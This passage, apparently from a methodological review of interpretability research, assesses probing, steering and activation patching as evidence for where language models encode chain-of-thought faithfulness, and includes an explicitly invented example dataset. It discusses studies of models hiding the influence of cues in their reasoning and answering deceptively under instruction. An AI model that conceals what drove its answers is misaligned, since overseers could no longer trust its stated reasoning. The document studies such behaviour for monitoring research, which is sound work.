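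A removal should eliminate the property and leave everything else intact. Eliminating the property completely is hard in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and removed up to 256 of their 768 dimensions, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases. The removal may also affect other information, because hundreds of directions that help predict one label can carry a lot else. Removing a random subspace of the same size controls for the number of directions removed but not for what they contain.

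*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scored several methods on both criteria. The projection method behind amnesic probing was among the two least reliable at nearly every layer. Nonlinear interventions did best in layers 1 to 9, and a linear method that changes a property's value instead of erasing it did best in layers 10 to 12. The paper suggests that later layers may encode properties more linearly. If so, the measured effect of a linear intervention can grow with depth because the intervention works better in later layers, even if the model relies on the property equally at every layer.

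### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with a real one from another run:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and a target prompt that differ in the property, and store the source activations.
2. Run the target prompt again, and replace the activation at one layer and position with the one from the source run.
3. Measure how far the output moves towards the source's output.

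*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) expresses this as a fraction:

$$E(L) = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

If the quantity $p$ is 0.2 in the target run, 0.8 in the source run and 0.35 after a patch at layer $L$, the effect is 0.25.

Patching a whole activation also copies everything else that the source run had computed, so the patch can succeed for reasons unrelated to the property. One control is to patch from a source that shares everything but the property. Another is to add a random vector of the same length as the difference between the two activations. As with steering, the researcher should confirm that a patch changes the output somewhere before interpreting a null result elsewhere.

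### Interventions near the output and far from it

Late interventions can change words directly. Leaving out the final rescaling, adding $\alpha v$ to the last layer changes the log-odds of word $a$ over word $b$ by

$$\alpha\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot v$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are again the words' unembedding rows. This amount doesn't depend on the prompt. If it equals 2, the odds of $a$ over $b$ rise about sevenfold at every token. A researcher who steers towards joy at the last layer might therefore only be raising the probability of "happy". If the direction doesn't line up with any such word, nothing happens, even in a model that relied on joy in earlier layers. Neither result is informative about the concept.

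Patching has a similar problem. Replacing the whole vector at the last token of the last layer reproduces the source run's output exactly, so a patching curve measured at the last token ends at 1 for every property. Its rise is therefore not evidence that the model uses the property in late layers.

Interventions at early layers have more layers after them, which may undo the change. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate the emotions in short stories. Steering along the probe's weights was ineffective at one layer but worked at seven layers at once, and they attribute the single-layer failure to later layers correcting for the change. But steering along the difference between class means worked at a single layer. The probe's weights may therefore have been a poor steering direction, since they can point far from the direction in which the classes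 differ.

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, steered the speech model Wav2Vec2 at an early layer to make recordings of male speakers resemble those of female speakers. At the next layer, steering raised the share of these recordings that a probe classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%. By the final layer, the effect had almost disappeared, and the share was about 40% with or without steering. The model's word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

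### Reading peaks and steering peaks

Many researchers steer at the layer where a probe does best. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. For the steering direction, they took the difference between the mean activations for an emotion and for neutral samples, and removed the two directions of greatest overall variance. They then added the result at 12% of the activation's length. A separate classifier scored the emotion of the generated text. The layers in this table count from 0:

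| Model | Layers | Probe peak | Steering peak | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In Qwen, steering at layer 27 raised the probability of joy by 0.021, and a random direction raised it by 0.019. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.549. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152, about seven times the effect at layer 27, with a confidence interval that just included zero. The layer 27 effect is also indistinguishable from zero, so neither ratio reliably measures the gap. Output quality held up reasonably well, with perplexity rising from 5.62 to 8.39 and little change in fluency or arithmetic accuracy.

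They had decided in advance to call probe accuracy and steering effect dissociated if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models had peaks at least five layers apart, but none had a correlation below 0.30. Probe accuracy was therefore a partial guide to where steering works. In Qwen, the probe had reached 95% of its maximum accuracy by layer 20, where steering peaked, so choosing the start of the plateau instead of the peak would have found a good layer. This would not have helped in MiniCPM, where the probe peaked before steering did. But steering four layers of MiniCPM had no detectable effect on joy, so the position of its steering peak is weak evidence.

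Layer 27 is Qwen's last layer, so steering there can act only by favouring particular words. The emotion words entered the model's top 50 candidates at layer 23 on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works best when the representation is stable but the model has not yet settled on a word. This fits Qwen, but their formula for predicting the best layer was off by nine layers for MiniCPM.

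Results varied more in the speech study, where Bourrel and colleagues compared probe accuracy at each layer with the largest reduction in errors from steering there. For speaker sex in Whisper, the rank correlation between the two was 0.004. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9, while steering worked best at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, the correlation was 0.64, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12 respectively. When they steered Whisper along the probe's weights instead of the class means, the correlation was −0.29, which was not significant.

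Steering reduced word errors only slightly, even in the settings where it helped. Bourrel and colleagues repeated 22 promising or instructive settings. In nine of them, the confidence interval for the change in word errors lay below zero, but the largest reduction was 0.68 percentage points. That reduction came from only 36 recordings, in a group whose error rate was 8.7 points above the comparison group's. A large shift in the probe's reading did not predict a large benefit. In one Whisper setting, the share of recordings that the next layer's probe assigned to the target group rose from 5.52% to 99.87%, but errors fell by only 0.24 points.

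*Encoded Early, Used Late* studies when a model registers how expert its conversation partner is. Its ExpertCollab dataset has 28 research-planning conversations of 12 turns each, between characters played by models. The characters range from a high-school student to a professor, and none states a credential. Probe accuracy for the partner's expertise peaked in early layers and fell to near chance before the middle of the network, while the character's own level, which the prompt specified, stayed readable throughout. Patching in the expertise difference at the peak layer barely changed a readout at a fixed late layer, and the paper places the causal effect in later layers.

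This suggests that a probe can read the signal in early layers but that the signal takes effect in late ones. However, the experiment measures the effect of a patch by a probe's confidence rather than by what the model writes, so it tests influence on later activations more than on behaviour. The effect will also tend to grow as the patch approaches the layer the probe reads, because there are fewer layers in between to weaken it. With 28 dialogues, the exact position of the probe's peak is uncertain, as the paper acknowledges.

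### Steering that failed and patching that worked

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, studied sentences such as "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is the one to leave, and "John promised Mary to leave", where John is. A model that picks the nearest noun gets the second kind wrong. They used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, 24 of each kind. When asked who leaves, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct was right on 25% of the "promised" sentences, but the best probe was right on 90%.

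They first steered this model at the probe's best layer, with both the probe's weights and the class-mean difference. No answer changed in the intended direction at any strength. At the highest strengths, steering favoured one answer option regardless of the sentence, so it did affect the output.

They then replaced the model's activations, from the probe's best layer through the last layer, with activations from other sentences (the donors). They measured how often a correct donor fixed a wrong answer, minus how often a wrong donor did.

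| Model | Best probe layer | Best patching layer | Net rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

The layers are nearly the same in the base models and ten apart in the instruction-tuned ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the layer at which the output can use the information. The experiment gives weaker support for a contrast between steering and patching, because steering failed at layer 16 and patching worked at layer 26. Patching at layer 20 also failed (−0.05). Steering at layer 26 would show whether the method or the layer made the difference.

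The patching search also started at the probe's best layer, so it couldn't have found an earlier causal layer. In the six smaller models, probes for the "promised" type did much worse on verbs they had not seen in training, so they probably relied partly on which verb was used. Only the 14-billion-parameter model's probes passed that test.

### Features that the probe reads and the model ignores

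Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, some of its components may not. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for the truth of statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384 learned directions. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

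They then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped:

| Removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation strength | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

In a separate comparison with sets of 23, features high on both rankings flipped 10.5% of answers and probe-only features flipped 5.9%. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips don't come from invalid output. The shared features' higher rate is partly expected, because one of the two rankings selected them for their influence on the answer. But features from the top of that ranking alone flipped only 5.4%.

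The title *Decodability is Not Causality* is broader than the paper's result. The probe's direction affected behaviour, and features chosen using the probe had almost the same effect as the whole direction when the selection accounted for how strongly they fire. Alignment with the probe's weights was a poor guide to a feature's effect, because a feature can align with the weights but almost never be active.

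### When probes do find causal layers

The same studies provide the strongest case for using probes to locate causal layers. Probe and steering peaks for age in HuBERT were one layer apart, and the layers found by probing and by patching were nearly the same in the two base language models. In *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks, interventions along probe directions in Pythia-160M had effect scores between 2.07 and 6.10 on twelve tasks, while random directions never scored above 0.05. Directions trained to change the output scored higher, between 3.49 and 12.14.

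Probes are a reasonable way to narrow a search, but they don't replace a sweep of interventions over layers. In Jiang's sweeps on the bracket task, the layer where the probe was best was not the layer where ablation did the most damage. In Pythia-160M, the probe was best at layer 11, but ablation reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points. In Mamba-130M, the probe was best at layer 23, where ablation reduced accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 46 points at layer 19. Since these are single-direction ablations, they show where the model is fragile, not where it depends on the information. The drops also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of about 20 points.

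### When a claim of encoding needs causal evidence

Claims that a property is decodable in late layers, or that a probe can serve as a detector, do not need causal evidence, and a null result from steering would not refute them.

Causal evidence is necessary when a paper claims that the model decides, knows or acts using the signal, or that changing the signal would fix a behaviour. The appropriate test of reliance is to remove the signal at several layers, confirm the removal with a refitted probe, and compare the effect with matched controls. The appropriate test of a fix is whether the behaviour changes, since an intervention can completely shift a probe's reading while the errors stay the same.

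If the concept is faithfulness, the researcher first has to say which behaviour should change, because steering might make a model mention a hint more often without making its answer depend any more on the steps it writes.

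## Published findings on faithfulness across layers

Five studies from 2026 come closest to testing whether late layers encode faithfulness, but they don't all measure the same property. Two examine reasoning labelled faithful or unfaithful. The other three examine the effect of removing certain internal features, the state of a puzzle, and a model's reaction to a document that contradicts its beliefs. In the Llama model that Angdembay and colleagues probed, the probe's peak ranged from layer 9 to layer 29 depending on the labels, so a late peak for one of these properties can't confirm a late peak for another.

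### Probing and steering for acknowledgment of a cue

*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, which later papers cite as Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), makes the claim most directly. Its abstract describes experiments on "thinking" models, which write long reasoning before they answer. Steering recovered monitorability at rates of up to 46%, with collateral effects below 5%. Off-policy steering vectors, which come from synthetic texts, worked about as well as on-policy ones, which come from the model's own reasoning. The abstract contains no probe scores, layer numbers or baselines. It is evidence that a direction linked to faithfulness can be read and steered somewhere in the middle-to-late layers, but weak evidence that the signal is stronger there than elsewhere or specific to faithfulness.

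*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a follow-up from July 2026, tests whether such steering works in other settings. The experiments use Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B on multiple-choice questions from GPQA, MMLU and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). Each prompt contains a cue that points to a wrong option: a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata tag, a piece of grading code, or a tip obtained through unauthorized access. A response counts as faithful if GPT-5-nano, a small language model, judged that it mentioned the cue.

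This label records whether a response mentions the cue. The follow-up concedes that mentioning it doesn't establish that the reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. The label also counts some harmless omissions as unfaithful, because the study kept responses whether or not the cue had influenced them. On MMLU with the professor cue, about 61 of Gemma-3 12B's 160 test responses (38%) didn't mention the cue, and only about 16 of those chose the professor's option. The other 45 or so may have ignored the professor, leaving no influence to disclose. Up to three quarters of the "unfaithful" class in this setting could therefore be faithful in the usual sense.

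The study's probes scored 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU, 0.62 to 0.94 on BBH, and 0.61 to 0.70 on GPQA at the layer with the highest test AUROC. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data, which is uninformative with so few examples. The follow-up calls its reported scores optimistic because it chose the layer using the test set.

The search over layers could account for much of the GPQA result. The highest AUROC there, 0.70, is for Qwen with the metadata cue, where only 41 of 283 training responses acknowledged the cue. If the test set had the same proportions, about 20 of its 139 responses acknowledged it, and the standard error of an AUROC at chance is about 0.07. The score is then 2.9 standard errors above chance, and multiplying the single-layer p-value by Qwen's 32 layers gives a corrected p-value of about 0.07. That correction is too strict for correlated layers, but it shows that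 the best of 32 layers could score close to 0.70 by chance.

The chosen layers do not support the premise that models encode faithfulness in their late layers. The table lists them for the 18 settings in which the study trained a vector on one cue and one question set.

| Model | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, GPQA | Grading code, GPQA | Insider tip, GPQA | Professor, BBH | Professor, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
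| Gemma-3 4B (34 layers) | 3 | 32 | 33 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B (32 layers) | 9 | 24 | 25 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B (48 layers) | 15 | 12 | 7 | 41 | 3 | 10 |

Five of the 18 layers are in the last third of the network, and choosing layers at random would put about six there. Noise in the scores scatters the best layer across the network, so the table isn't evidence against a late signal either.

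To steer, the study added a vector of length 5 at the chosen layer for every token the model generated. With the professor cue, this raised the share of Gemma-3 12B's responses that acknowledged the cue by 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. Gemma-3 4B hardly changed, and Qwen changed only slightly, on GPQA. The 26-point rise came from steering at an early layer, 10 of 48. With the insider tip, though, steering at layer 41 raised the share by 18 points on GPQA. Each setting had its own layer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of the questions or the cue.

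These results also help in interpreting the workshop paper's 46% recovery rate. According to the follow-up, that rate counts only the responses that were unfaithful before steering, and the workshop paper reports any that got worse separately, as collateral effects. On GPQA with the professor cue, steering Gemma-3 12B made 22% of all responses start mentioning the cue and 16% stop. Since 45% had been silent before steering, the recovery rate would be about 49%, even though acknowledgment rose by only 6 points overall. On MMLU, the effect was much more targeted, with 29% starting and 3% stopping. The workshop paper's collateral figure, which its abstract gives as "below 5%", is therefore as important as its recovery rate.

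Successful steering also does not identify the direction in which a model represents faithfulness. The follow-up built steering vectors in four ways, two from differences between class means and two by optimizing a vector until the model was likely to write a chosen text. In a comparison on GPQA, the optimized vectors were almost at right angles to the others (cosine at most 0.04), but on MMLU all four kinds raised Gemma-3 12B's acknowledgment by 24 to 28 points. One of the optimized vectors came from a target text that named no cue. The experiments compare steered responses only with unsteered ones, not with responses steered by random vectors of the same length.

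### More disclosure or more use of the cue

Acknowledgment might rise because steering makes the cue more salient, so that the model relies on it more and therefore mentions it more. To check for this, the follow-up counted a response as using the cue if it chose the cued option, and counted that use as hidden if the response didn't mention the cue. The table gives the rates for Gemma-3 12B before and after steering.

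| Setting | Used the cue | Acknowledged the cue | Hidden share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professor cue | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.62 → 0.89 | 0.31 → 0.05 |
| GPQA, professor cue | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.39 → 0.37 |
| GPQA, all four cues | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.42 |

Use of the cue barely changed, so the data don't support the worry. Choosing the cued option is a reasonable sign that a model used the cue, because 76% to 87% of the models' errors fell on that option, compared with a third for typical errors on a four-option question. This measure misses cases in which the cue influenced the reasoning without changing the answer.

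But much of the added acknowledgment is unrelated to hidden use. On MMLU, about 42 more of the 160 responses mentioned the professor after steering. By the rounded rates in the table, the number that both used and acknowledged the cue rose from about 35 to about 53. The other 24 or so added mentions were in responses that chose a different option. Some of these may be accurate, if the model considered the professor's opinion and rejected it. Others may describe a consideration that did not affect the answer, which would make the reasoning less faithful but increase its score. The follow-up raises the same possibility for GPQA, where hidden use hardly fell.

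### Concepts shared by direct answers and reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, report that faithfulness generally peaks in mid-to-late layers. They didn't train a probe or label any text as unfaithful. Instead, they measured the causal effect of features that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning:

1. Ask the model a question and store the residual stream at the position of its direct answer.
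2. Let the model write its reasoning first, and store the residual stream at the position of the answer that follows. Keep only questions where the two answers agree.
3. Pass both activations through the same sparse autoencoder, and list the features that are active in both.
4. Subtract the shared features from the direct-answer activation $r$ to get $r'$, and measure how far the probability of the answer $\hat y$ falls:

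$$\Delta p = P(\hat y \mid r) - P(\hat y \mid r')$$

If removing the shared features lowers the probability of the answer from 0.8 to 0.3, then $\Delta p$ is 0.5. Wang and colleagues treat a large drop as evidence of faithfulness and a drop near zero as a possible sign of post-hoc rationalization. They applied the measure to Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes each of Gemma-2 and Qwen3, on four question sets covering mathematics, logic and science.

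Wang and colleagues' controls show that the shared features matter more than most others. Removing equally many random features from the rest hardly changed the answer, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. But removing the same number of the strongest features lowered the probability slightly more than removing the shared ones did. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that shared features are nearly as potent as the strongest ones, despite not being chosen for strength. The two sets may also largely coincide, in which case the result is little evidence about sharing.

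Overlap between the two activations poorly predicted the causal effect. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median $\Delta p$ only 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation. This is good evidence that similarity alone doesn't show that the shared features drive the answer.

The larger problem is that unfaithful reasoning can also produce a high $\Delta p$. A skip-step model, for example, ignores its written steps, so its activation at the answer would be nearly the same with and without the reasoning. Nearly all its features would be shared, and removing them would destroy the answer. This model would therefore score close to the maximum, even though it is unfaithful under the interventional definition. Keeping only questions where the answers agree makes the problem worse, because both activations then carry features that favour the same next word. Dual-target probing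 is meant to separate this next-word signal from a decision.

A high $\Delta p$ also doesn't mean that the reasoning discloses what mattered. In a case study, some shared features with a strong causal effect corresponded to concepts that the model never mentioned in its reasoning. The follow-up's judge could label such a text unfaithful even though its $\Delta p$ was high.

### What a causal peak means on a flat curve

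The depth profiles differ between model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few layers had most of the effect, while in the Qwen3 models $\Delta p$ stayed high across most of the network. Within a family, the larger model had a higher $\Delta p$ overall, and its low values were confined to fewer and earlier layers.

If the model wrote the relevant features into the residual stream early and needed them at the end, removing them at any layer in between could do the same damage, which would produce a flat, high curve. The highest point on such a curve is largely noise, as it is on a probe's plateau. For Qwen3, the informative layer is therefore the one where the effect first becomes large, and "mid-to-late peak" would be a misleading description of the curve.

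Llama's localized peak is more informative, but it shows where the answer is most sensitive to losing a particular set of features, which doesn't measure where the model represents faithfulness. Each layer has its own autoencoder, which may capture more of the activation at some depths than at others, and the number of shared features can vary by layer. The size-matched control doesn't correct for these differences because it compares sets of features within a layer. Later layers can also compensate for an early removal.

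This evidence mainly concerns the sixth premise, that the model uses the signal. It supports the claim that answers depend on features shared by both ways of answering, often most strongly in the later half of the network. It doesn't test whether any layer distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning.

### Probes that read the state of a task

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, have both a measure of reliance on the written steps and probes at every layer, but the probes don't predict the reliance. To measure it, they corrupt one step, delete all the steps after it, and compute how much confidence the model loses in the right answer:

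$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

LD is the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer, divided by a constant for each model so that models are comparable. The score is the percentage by which LD falls when the reasoning is corrupted, so a gap that shrinks from 4 to 1 scores 75, and one that grows from 4 to 6 scores −50. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the average score was 84.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and −52.5 for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma solved 99% of these puzzles, and corrupting its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. That is strong evidence that Gemma's answers there don't depend on the written steps. High scores are harder to interpret, because the measure combines the effect of the error with the effect of losing every later step.

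The probes read intermediate states at the last token of each step. They predicted how many brackets were still open on bracket-matching puzzles, the final truth value on PrOntoQA, and the operation in each step on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In Gemma, a probe recovered the number of open brackets with 82.0% accuracy, although the model got none of the bracket puzzles right when it wrote out its reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the correct state but fails to use it. The probe may instead read a number that the step has just stated. Comparing it with a text baseline would show whether this is the case.

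Neither explanation concerns faithfulness. A probe for open brackets can succeed whether or not the model relies on its reasoning. The study would come much closer to supporting the claim if its probes predicted the NLDD of each text. It already has the data to test this, with activations from every layer and a reliance score for each corrupted step.

Ye and colleagues' main finding is a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the chain, beyond which further steps contribute little. The horizon is a position in the written text, unrelated to the last third of the layers. On GSM8K, it is step 5 of 6, so only one step lies beyond it. The study's measures of the activations' geometry come from the middle layer alone, so they can't show a change with depth either.

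### A direction for overriding a document

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies the faithfulness of summaries, meaning whether they report what the source document claims. Its dataset has 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a template, but one makes a claim that the model agrees with and the other makes a conflicting claim. A language model judged each summary, counting it as faithful if it reported the claim unmodified, with or without a separate disclaimer.

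"Emergent" in the title refers to model size and training. The gap in faithfulness between agreeable and conflicting documents was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, the gap grew from 4.2 to 31.2 points during DPO, a training stage that teaches a model to prefer some responses to others. Only the experiments on the activations of Gemma-3-27B provide evidence for claims about layers.

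In that model, a linear probe separated the two kinds of document with 98.2% accuracy. The label records which document the model received, so it is fixed before the model writes its summary. A probe that detected whether a claim was true would do about as well, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that truth could be read from all middle and late layers of a smaller model. The probe could also misclassify summaries. In a subset of 30 safety-related cases, the model wrote 12 unfaithful summaries. If all 30 documents made conflicting claims, as seems likely, a perfect detector of conflict would wrongly flag the other 18 as unfaithful.

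The interventions are more informative. At layer 30, the difference between the activations for conflicting and agreeable documents lay almost entirely along one direction, and removing that direction made 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries faithful. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 65% to 99%. Steering along the corresponding direction at layer 25 raised the share of faithful summaries from 76.0% to 93.0%. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so both interventions fall in its first half. Activations near the middle of the network therefore affect whether the model reports a claim it disagrees with.

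Zahraei and colleagues call this an "override direction" rather than a faithfulness direction. When they projected it onto the vocabulary, it separated words that attribute a claim to its source from words that introduce an objection. Steering along it may change how the model frames a claim without changing any internal representation of whether the summary is faithful. Their caution is right, and it applies equally to a chain-of-thought direction that might promote phrases such as "the professor suggests".

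### The five studies compared

The last column of the table lists what each study would need to support a claim that late layers encode the faithfulness of reasoning.

| Study | What it measures | Token position | Layers | Controls | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* | Faithful against unfaithful reasoning, by probing and steering | Not given in the abstract | Middle to late | Synthetic against on-policy vectors; collateral effects | Comparison of late with early layers; text baseline; random directions |
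| *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* | Whether the response mentions a cue | Whole response for class-mean vectors; every generated token for steering | Best layers from 1 to 41, in models with 32 to 48 | Four kinds of vector; transfer between cues and question sets; use of the cue | Layer chosen without the test set; random directions; only responses that the cue influenced |
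| Wang and colleagues | Drop in the answer's probability without shared features | Answer | Usually mid-to-late; high across most layers in Qwen3 | Random, size-matched and strongest features | Reasoning known to be unfaithful; correction for differences between layers |
| Ye and colleagues | Reliance on written steps; separate probes for task states | Last token of each step, for the probes | All, for the probes | Paraphrased steps; separate test data for the probes | Probes that predict reliance |
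| Zahraei and colleagues | Conflict between a document and the model's beliefs; faithfulness of summaries | Not comparable, since the task is summarizing | 25 and 30 of 62 | Paired documents; projection onto the vocabulary | Probes that predict faithful output; a test on reasoning |

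## Combining probes, separation metrics and controls in one test

None of the five studies in the previous section ran every control that the claim "faithfulness becomes linearly decodable in late layers" needs. One study could run them all, in this order:

1. Before storing any activations, write down the labels, the token position, the layers that count as early, middle and late, the smallest effect worth reporting, and the conditions for each verdict.
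2. Split the data by question, so that all texts about one question fall in the same fold.
3. Train and test a linear probe at every layer, and compute a selection-corrected p-value for the best one.
4. At every layer, subtract the scores of a text-only classifier, a probe that sees only the question, and a control task.
5. Test the late-minus-early difference directly, with a bootstrap over questions.
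6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 within right answers and within wrong answers.
7. Test the probes on texts with a second kind of faithfulness label.
8. Intervene on the activations only if the paper claims that the model uses the signal.

Han and colleagues decided beforehand when they would call the next-word signal and the answer signal separate. The probe for the next candidate had to score at least 3 standard errors and 0.15 above chance, and the probe for the final answer less than 3 standard errors above chance. The gap between them had to be at least 0.10, with an interval above zero, on at least 150 texts. In one experiment, on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probe read the next option letter with an accuracy of 0.794. But a probe trained on shuffled labels still scored 0.426, above the chance level of one third, because models tend to discuss the options in order. Han and colleagues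 therefore did not call the signals separate, although the gap would have been 0.33 even with the shuffled score as the baseline.

The split by question follows the same logic as the one in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms that vision-language models raise about construction sites. The study kept both images of each of its 355 matched pairs in the same fold, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a scene from its training data.

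### Subtracting the baselines

A text-only classifier has the same score whichever layer the probe reads, so subtracting that score lowers the probe's whole layer curve by a constant. This comparison can show that the probe does no better than a classifier using the text alone, but it can't explain a rise with depth. A question-only probe and a control task can explain such a rise because their scores can also change from layer to layer.

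Subtracting a baseline's AUROC from a probe's is also crude, because AUROCs aren't additive. Suppose a baseline signal gives an AUROC of 0.65, and a probe that combines it with an independent signal reaches 0.75. If both signals are Gaussian, the independent signal would have an AUROC of 0.71 by itself, so the difference of 0.10 understates how well it separates the classes.

Angdembay and colleagues found that a probe can add information to a baseline with a similar AUROC. On Llama's wrong answers, the scores of their probe and of the GPT-4o-mini judge were nearly uncorrelated (0.05), and combining the two gave a modest but significant improvement over the judge alone. Subtracting one AUROC from the other would have made it look as if the probe added nothing. A better statistic is the gain in AUROC from adding the probe's score to a classifier that already has the baseline scores.

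A network with random weights is a further baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper reports a similar result for a randomly initialized BERT, where a probe predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. It proposes comparing every finding with results from the same architecture with random weights, and lists narrower variants, such as randomizing single blocks. Randomizing only the late blocks would show whether a late rise depends on what those blocks learned in training.

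### Late, early and middle

The late layers have to score higher than both the early and the middle layers, because a curve that rises in the middle layers and then stays flat also has a large late-minus-early difference.

Researchers also have to choose the score before they see the results. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), probes on four reasoning models had AUROCs near 1.0 through most of the network, and on school arithmetic problems almost from the first layers. The same probes were poorly calibrated in the lower layers, meaning their predicted probabilities did not match how often they were right, and their calibration improved significantly in the middle layers. A researcher who chose the score after seeing both curves could place the signal in either the lower or the middle layers.

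### What separation metrics add

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, in arguing for geometric measures, that a probe's accuracy depends on the regularization, the optimizer, the stopping rule and the split. A separation metric needs no training, so it measures the geometry without most of these choices.

A separation metric can't replace a held-out probe, because the claim is about predicting the labels of new texts. Agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation, since both use the same activations and labels, and a confound that separates the classes will usually raise both scores.

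In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they took to require deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Probe accuracy for the type of reasoning rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32 of 40, where the three classes also formed clearly separate clusters. But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe could get every question right by recognizing the benchmark. The benchmarks even differed in format, with two answer options per question in one and four in the others.

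### Patterns of results

The table lists combinations of results and what each would mean.

| Pattern | Reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and separation both rise late | Fits late encoding, if the rise survives the controls | Baselines, and right and wrong answers separately |
| Separation rises late, probe stays flat | Decodability did not emerge late; the activations may have grown, or the probe may be at its ceiling | Whitened, cross-validated distance |
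| Probe rises late, separation stays flat | The label becomes more decodable, probably along directions with little variance | Whitened distance; a probe on fewer dimensions |
| Both rise late, but only to the level of the text baseline | Late layers may only make readable what the words already reveal | A stronger text model; the gain from adding the probe to it |
| Both rise late for one type of label only | The claim holds for that label, not for faithfulness in general | Transfer between labels, with enough texts to detect it |
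| Probe is high in late layers, but interventions do nothing | The label is readable, and nothing shows that the model uses it | Whether the intervention can change the output at all; other directions |

### An invented data set

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model with 32 layers answers each of 200 questions twice, and annotators label 200 of the 400 answers faithful and the other 200 unfaithful.

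| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 140 | 80 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 120 |

Labeling every wrong answer unfaithful gives an AUROC of 0.65. The researcher decides beforehand to read the last token of each text and to count layers 1–10 as early, 11–21 as middle and 22–32 as late. A difference passes if it is at least 0.05 and its 95% interval lies above zero. It fails if the whole interval lies below 0.05, and otherwise it is undetermined.

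Each of five test folds has 40 questions, with 40 faithful and 40 unfaithful texts. The folds use different probes, whose scores may be on different scales, so the researcher pairs each unfaithful text only with the faithful texts in its fold, giving 1,600 pairs per fold and 8,000 in all. At layer 28, the unfaithful text scores higher in 5,760 pairs, an AUROC of 0.72, which is the highest of the 32 layers. The researcher then shuffles the labels 999 times, separately among right and wrong answers, and the best layer's AUROC is at least 0.72 in two of those runs. The p-value, corrected for choosing the best layer, is (2 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.003.

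The table averages the results over each group of layers. All rows are AUROCs except the two distances.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
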